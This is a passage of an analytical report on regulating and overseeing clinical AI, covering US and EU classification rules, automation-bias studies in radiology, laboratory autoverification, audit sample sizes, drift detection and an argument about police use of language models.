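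This duty does not require a person to approve every output. The Act requires something similar only for remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators did not write the same rule for medical AI, so Vara's monitoring of its mammography software could count towards the duty, even though no radiologist would read the mammograms the software clears. Whether the monitoring is enough would depend on whether someone could notice a fault in time to intervene, and the Act sets no figure for that.

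### Function, reviewability and consequence

The next table compares how the two systems would usually treat the main tasks. Details of a particular product could change the answer.

| Task | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Booking appointments | Not a device, because the function is administrative | Not on the high-risk list |
| Staff rosters | Not a device | High-risk if tasks depend on behaviour or personal traits |
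| Treatment options for a doctor, with reasons | Not a device if it meets all four conditions | Often high-risk, as a medical device |
| Emergency triage | Usually a device, because the decision is urgent | High-risk by name |
| Reading scans or retinal photographs | A device, because it analyses images | Usually high-risk, as a medical device |

American law first classifies software by its function, which settles most questions about scheduling and images. For software that advises clinicians, the classification then depends on whether they can review the basis for the advice. Consequences mostly affect how strictly a device is regulated, though the FDA's grid for generative AI would give them more weight. The EU's AI Act starts with a system's purpose and the consequences of its use.

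American and European law differ most over the clinician's role. In the United States, software can fall outside device regulation if a doctor has the time and information to check its advice. In Europe, human involvement alone does not take a listed use off the list, as Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes in its summary of the draft guidelines. The American approach avoids burdening software that a competent person checks, but it depends on that person actually checking. The European approach doesn't assume that this happens, so even a careful hospital that reviews every case gets no regulatory relief for doing so.

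Neither American device law nor the EU AI Act's high-risk rules cover predictive overbooking, although Samorani and colleagues found that it can make Black patients wait longer. In the United States, the software counts as administrative. In Europe, appointment booking is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The software would profile patients, but profiling only removes an exemption for uses already on the list. Discrimination law may still apply to the clinic, but someone would first have to compare waits by race, and neither set of rules would require the software's maker to do so.

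## What human review catches, and how audits and alarms can replace it

American law exempts some medical software because a doctor can check its advice, and many hospitals have someone review every output of their AI systems. Review is expensive, so it matters how many of the software's mistakes reviewers catch and how often they overrule it when it is right.

### People and AI together, on average

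*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, an AI, and the two together did a task. The paper reports the differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) so that experiments with different scoring systems can be compared.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 per cent interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger (−0.27) in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, as they do in screening and triage. In tasks where people create something, such as a text, the combination did better by 0.19, but this could be due to chance.

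Combining people with AI beat either alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One study gave people an AI with the same accuracy for three tasks, and the table shows two of them.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

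In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, reviewers help least with tasks that the AI does better than they do.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the automated work. Still, the pattern is the same in an almost entirely different set of studies.

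Comparison with the better of the two is a strict test. An organisation would have to know beforehand which one is better, and picking the winner after seeing the scores overstates its performance, because some of its score is luck. Averages also don't show which mistakes people prevent. A reviewer who slightly lowers overall accuracy could still be worth having if they catch the rare mistake that would kill someone.

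### Mammograms with a wrong suggestion

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested whether radiologists notice when an AI is wrong. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and put each into a standard category of suspicion. They also saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results.

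| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got most of these cases wrong. But the table may exaggerate the harm, because correct suggestions could have raised the figures in the first column. Comparing each reader's results with and without AI would be better.

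In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same ones with a commercial AI product. The set included 14 cancers that the product had missed. The readers' median sensitivity for those cancers was 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often with AI.

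The product had wrongly flagged another 14 mammograms. Readers' specificity on these rose from 21 to 39 per cent with AI, so they did not simply follow the software. However, the study is small and everybody read without AI first. One would expect both changes if readers had merely become less willing to recall women by the second round. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that median reading time rose from 25 seconds when the software marked nothing to 34 seconds when it made four or more marks.

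Experienced readers are sometimes less swayed by AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, the inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" 19 times out of 30 without the AI's finding and 7 times out of 30 with it. The very experienced readers chose it 19 times out of 30 in both cases. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, readers followed deliberately wrong advice about a third of the time.

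Other studies find that AI makes radiologists more accurate overall. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* reports this for 150 mammography examinations, half of them with cancer. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, describes a study from July 2026 in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. These results are compatible with Taib's because, if the AI is usually right, its correct answers can help more than its mistakes hurt. But a reviewer's job is to catch the AI's mistakes, and the readers in Taib's study were much worse at this when they could see the AI's answer.

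Rare errors are even harder to catch. Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), points out that people searching images miss a larger share of disease when it is rarer. As the software improves, its reviewer sees fewer mistakes and becomes more likely to overlook the next one.

### Radiologists who were given AI predictions

Reviewers can also trust an AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's estimated probabilities of disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Five chest specialists provided the reference standard.

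The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, and they took 4 per cent longer. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not use, brought the radiologists' answers 4 per cent closer to the specialists'.

The average hides two opposite effects. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that disease was absent, and got worse when it was unsure. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source of information:

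log odds of disease, after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds before seeing it)

A radiologist who perfectly combined the AI's prediction with their own reading would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count only what the AI added to that reading. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d. If the AI's prediction alone multiplied the odds of disease by ten, radiologists reacted as though it multiplied them by only 1.8.

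They also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a disease that one patient in ten has. The AI also reports 30 per cent, because of the same shadow. She has learned very little, but 30 per cent is well above the usual rate, so it feels like new evidence. With the estimated weights, she would raise her own figure to about 40 per cent.

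Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see the AI's prediction. They used an AI model from 2019. A better model that also read the clinical history would leave the radiologist with less to add.

### When review helps

Human review is most useful when the reviewer has information the software lacks. A head nurse who knows that two colleagues can't work together can improve a roster that satisfies every written rule. A radiologist who has read the patient's history has a similar advantage over software that is given only the image.

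The order in which the radiologist and the AI assess an examination also matters. Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI's. In the PRAIM mammography study, AI warnings helped radiologists find more cancers. These warnings appeared only after a radiologist had dismissed a suspicious examination, so the AI served as a check on the radiologist's reading.

Dividing a task between people and AI may also help. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when each did different parts, though the studies also differed in other ways. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) cites research suggesting that AI should screen low-risk patients first, but give a second opinion on high-risk patients after a specialist has seen them. For some patients in between, where uncertainty is greatest, the best choice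 was to use no AI.

The evidence for giving reviewers more information is mixed. An RSNA press release on the Dratsch experiment suggests showing users the probability of each output and teaching them how the system reasons. But the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment saw probabilities and did not improve. The 2024 analysis found no significant benefit from confidence levels or explanations, while the 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations.

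Without any of these advantages, review adds little safety for the time it takes. In Storey's silent trial, the software missed something significant in about 1 in 400 of the chest X-rays it cleared. At a minute per X-ray, a radiologist who caught every miss would need nearly seven hours to find each one. At the 39 per cent sensitivity from Taib's study, finding each one would take 17 hours. Finding one tumour may be worth that, but in the same time the radiologist could read about 1,000 X-rays from the backlog.

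### How laboratories release results automatically

Hospital laboratories already use light oversight on a large scale when they check whether blood test results are believable before sending them to doctors. With *autoverification*, software releases any result that passes a set of written rules, and a specialist or technologist looks at the rest.

Çinpolat (2026), in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, describes the rules at a Turkish university hospital whose laboratory runs about 270,000 tests a month. The software holds a result back if it fails any of these checks:

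- The analyser must have measured its quality-control samples correctly and raised no warning, for example about a clot.
- The sample must be fit to test. Burst blood cells, for instance, can distort some results.
- The result must lie within set limits, usually the normal range plus an allowance for measurement error. A dangerously high or low value always goes to a person.
- It must not differ too much from the patient's last result, if there is one from the past 90 days. This is called a *delta check*.
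- Related results must make sense together. A potassium level above 7 with very low calcium suggests that a preservative has contaminated the sample.

The limit for the delta check comes from a formula:

largest acceptable change = 1.96 × √2 × √(CVa² + CVi²)

CVa is the variation of the measurement itself and CVi is the natural variation within a healthy person, both as percentages. The formula includes √2 because both the old and new results vary. For potassium, the Turkish laboratory's limit is 14.4 per cent. If a patient's potassium was 4.0 last month and is 4.8 today, both values are normal, but the 20 per cent change exceeds the limit, so the software holds the result. The patient may be getting ill, or the tube may contain somebody else's blood. The factor of 1.96 means about 1 stable patient in 20 will fail the check by chance.

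According to Çinpolat, laboratories usually release 75 to 95 per cent of results automatically. The table adds figures for some individual laboratories. The thyroid figures come from *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026), and the clotting figures come from *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays*.

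| Tests | Single results released | Whole samples released |
|---|---|---|
| Blood chemistry and hormones, Türkiye | 71% | 21% |
| Thyroid, Beijing | 83–91% | 75–78% |
| Blood clotting | 91–96% | 79% |

The Turkish figure for whole samples is low because one tube may undergo many tests, and a single odd result holds up the full report. A normal range typically covers 95 per cent of healthy people, so a healthy person who has 20 independent tests has a 64 per cent chance of at least one result outside the normal range.

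The Turkish system cut the median time to a result by 6 minutes for emergency tests and 12 minutes for routine ones. But while staff were still checking the software's decisions, small changes in voltage or water conductivity slightly altered some patients' electrolyte results. The errors were too small to trip any rule, so the software kept approving those results until a person noticed. The laboratory then narrowed the limits. Çinpolat did not measure how many wrong results the software released after that, because nobody compared its decisions with a specialist's for every sample.

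Specialists are also an imperfect standard. In *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results*, Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues (2022) tested their rules on more than three million results. According to Çinpolat, seven independent reviewers in that study showed only minimal to moderate agreement with the rules.

Most of these checks compare the result with something outside the measurement, such as a sample of known content or the patient's own history. Screening software could do the same. An eye-screening program that kept each patient's suspicion scores could hold back a negative result whenever the score had risen sharply since last year, even if it was still below the threshold.

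### How many outputs to audit

When nobody reviews every output, the organisation relies on a random sample to estimate the software's error rate, p. The chance of finding no errors in n audited outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3 ÷ n. If an audit finds no errors, the organisation can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 3 ÷ n.

| Outputs audited, with no error found | The true error rate could still be |
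|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Gao and colleagues had senior technologists check 151 of the 4,540 thyroid results that their software released during a trial, and they found no mistakes. They could have found none even if 2 per cent of the released results were wrong. Over the next three months the software released 43,224 results, so as many as 850 could have been wrong. The real number is probably much lower, but the audit was too small to show that.

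The same arithmetic applies to Utah's acne pilot, which relaxes its review after 100 patients and again after 500. If none of the first 100 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3 per cent. After 500 patients without serious harm, it could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, or 60 people in every 10,000. The pilot also requires 95 per cent agreement with physicians. If physicians agree with the AI on 95 of the first 100 patients, the long-run agreement rate could be as low as 90 per cent. These stages can expose a system that makes frequent errors, but they cannot rule out rare harms, so the later sampling has to continue for as long as the service runs.

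Noticing that a system has got worse takes even more audits. Suppose the error rate was 1 per cent and an auditor wants to know if it rises to 2 per cent. The auditor accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. With p₀ as the old rate and p₁ as the new one, the number of audits needed is approximately:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

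This gives about 800. The auditor would expect 8 errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one. An alarm set at 13 errors would detect the rise about four times in five, with a false-alarm rate of roughly 6 per cent.

A service that issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and audits 10 per cent of them would need eight months to complete 800 audits. By then it would have issued about 160 faulty prescriptions instead of 80. Checking the results more often shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. An alarm that is tested on fresh data every month, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate each time, has a 46 per cent chance of going off at least once in a year when nothing is wrong.

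### Why audits must include negatives

Specialists examine the people whom the software flags, so an audit mainly has to look for disease among those it clears.

In eye screening where 5 per cent of people have disease, the IDx-DR software, at its trial accuracy, would clear 868 of every 1,000 people, including about 6 with disease. An audit of 300 negatives would find 2 of these missed cases on average. Less than 1 per cent of the negatives would be wrong, but the software would miss about 1 in 8 people with disease. If it began to miss 1 in 4, the error rate among negatives would still be only about 1.5 per cent, and detecting the change would require auditing roughly 1,100 negatives. An audit report should therefore give the estimated share of disease missed as well as the share of negatives that are wrong.

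Auditors can save effort by sampling more heavily where mistakes are likely. In the Norwegian mammography data, most cancers the software would have cleared had scores close to the threshold. But auditors must also sample some of the lowest scores, because a new fault could appear anywhere.

The auditor should not know what the software decided, or the audit will have the same bias as ordinary review. One way to hide the decision is to mix cleared and flagged scans and remove the labels. Adding old cases with known disease keeps the auditor alert and measures how often they miss it. If an auditor spots only 70 per cent of errors, an audit that finds none in 300 cases can rule out only error rates above 1.4 per cent, rather than above 1 per cent.

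### Drift and late answers

In 2024, faulty HbA1c blood tests, which measure average blood sugar over recent months, wrongly indicated that some people in England had diabetes. One model of analyser had begun to read too high, which South Tees Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust attributes to the manufacturer's calibration material. BBC's *Error leaves 55,000 diabetes patients needing new tests* gives the scale of the retesting, and Healthcare Management's *NHSE reveals 18 trusts with flawed diabetes tests* lists the trusts affected. Some patients took drugs they did not need, according to Patient Safety Learning.

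Neither a person nor a rule could easily have caught this error by checking results one at a time. Suppose the analyser reads 2 units too high and a patient's true value is 46. The report will show 48, which is an ordinary result but also the usual threshold for diabetes. It would also pass a delta check. The laboratory in *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* allows a change of up to 8.5 per cent, and the change here is about 4 per cent.

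The error is much easier to see in an average because it affects every patient. If results vary between patients with a standard deviation of 12 units, about 220 results are enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 2 units. A busy laboratory could collect those in a day or two. Çinpolat regrets that the Turkish system had no such real-time check on patients' results.

An average can also change because the patients have changed, so a comparison helps. NHS England Digital's *National Diabetes Audit NDA HbA1c analyser issue detailed analysis file* compared new diagnoses at practices that used an affected laboratory with those at practices that did not. Nationally, diagnoses of type 2 diabetes were 4 per cent higher than expected in 2024.

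AI systems can drift in the same way, for example when a clinic replaces its camera. Averages again give the earliest warning. A hospital can track image quality, the distribution of the software's scores and the share of cases it flags, all without knowing any patient's true condition. It can also rerun a fixed set of old cases after each software update, which would reveal a change in the software but not in the patients or the camera.

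None of these signals shows directly whether the software's answers are still right, and the hospital may learn the truth about new cases late. A cancer missed at screening may not appear for two years. If the maker updates the software every six months, the results will by then describe a version the hospital stopped using long ago. Experts can regrade a recent sample to find some errors sooner, but they will miss some of the same disease the software missed. The hospital still needs the late outcomes to find out how much the experts missed.

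Returning to human reading after an alarm, as in Vara's system, protects only later patients. The hospital can recheck earlier cases only if it kept the images and a record of which software version read them.

### Loss of skill among the people who take over

A screening programme can return to human reading only if it still has enough people who can do the job. If software reads 70 per cent of the programme's mammograms and then has to stop, the radiologists' workload more than triples at once. A programme that had reduced its staff in the meantime could not cope, however skilled the remaining radiologists were.

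Reviewers' skill may also decline. Gaube and colleagues describe taking over from a failing system as the least demanding form of effective oversight, but even that requires people who understand the situation well enough to do it. In an automated laboratory, specialists see mostly unusual results, much as radiologists would see mostly difficult scans if AI ruled out the normal ones.

Researchers know little about how fast this happens. The experiments in the two large analyses mostly compare short-term performance with and without AI, and the 2026 analysis does not establish how working with AI changes people's skills over time. In the Dratsch experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best, and they had gained that experience by reading thousands of images themselves. Trainees who always see the AI's answer first may therefore never become as good at spotting its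 mistakes. In an editorial on Taib's study, quoted by AuntMinnie, the Viennese radiologist Paola Clauser calls for particular care in preparing young radiologists.

Audits in which radiologists read an unlabelled sample from scratch give them regular practice on ordinary cases and let the hospital measure how well they read without AI. A programme could also switch the software off for occasional sessions to prepare radiologists for a failure.

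### The argument from policing

The software discussed so far has a narrow task with a fixed set of answers. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) argues that human oversight breaks down when police forces use general-purpose AI, meaning systems built on large language models that will attempt almost any task described in words.

Relins and Birks say that with a narrow tool, the person and the software do different jobs. A face-matching program gives a score with a known error rate, and an officer decides what it means given the rest of the case. A language model that summarises the evidence does the officer's own job. To find an important omission, the officer has to read all the evidence, so the summary saves no time. An officer who doesn't read it can only judge whether the summary sounds convincing, and language models write convincingly whether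 or not they are right. Relins and Birks call it "incoherent" to promise both the time saved and the safety of a full check.

They also doubt that organisations can reserve close review for high-stakes uses. An incident summary may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child is in danger. They recommend that police forces stop using general-purpose AI in operations until researchers develop ways to evaluate it for particular policing tasks.

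The argument about summaries is convincing, and it resembles Xiang Li's point about the doctor who reviews an AI's treatment plan. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so. An officer who signs a summary they had no time to check is in that position.

But Relins and Birks are too generous to narrow tools. The mammography product in Taib's study does one task and has measurable accuracy, yet experienced readers missed most of the cancers it missed. Their reading also overlapped with the software's. Agarwal's radiologists had extra information from the clinical history but combined it badly with the AI's predictions.

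They are also too strict about general-purpose models, because they count any system built on one as general-purpose, however narrow its task. Suppose a police force uses a language model only to copy the date and location from incident reports into a form. The permitted answers are fixed, and a clerk can check each one against the report in seconds. If 3,000 randomly chosen entries contain no mistakes, the force can be fairly sure that the error rate is below 0.1 per cent, whatever kind of model produced them. The force would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model, and watch for new kinds of report.

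A force could audit summaries too. For a random sample of cases, an experienced officer would read all the evidence and list what a summary must include before seeing the AI's version. This is slow, but only the sampled cases need it. The audit produces a meaningful error rate only if experienced officers largely agree on what to include. If they disagree, the force has to settle that question before it can measure how often the AI gets it wrong.
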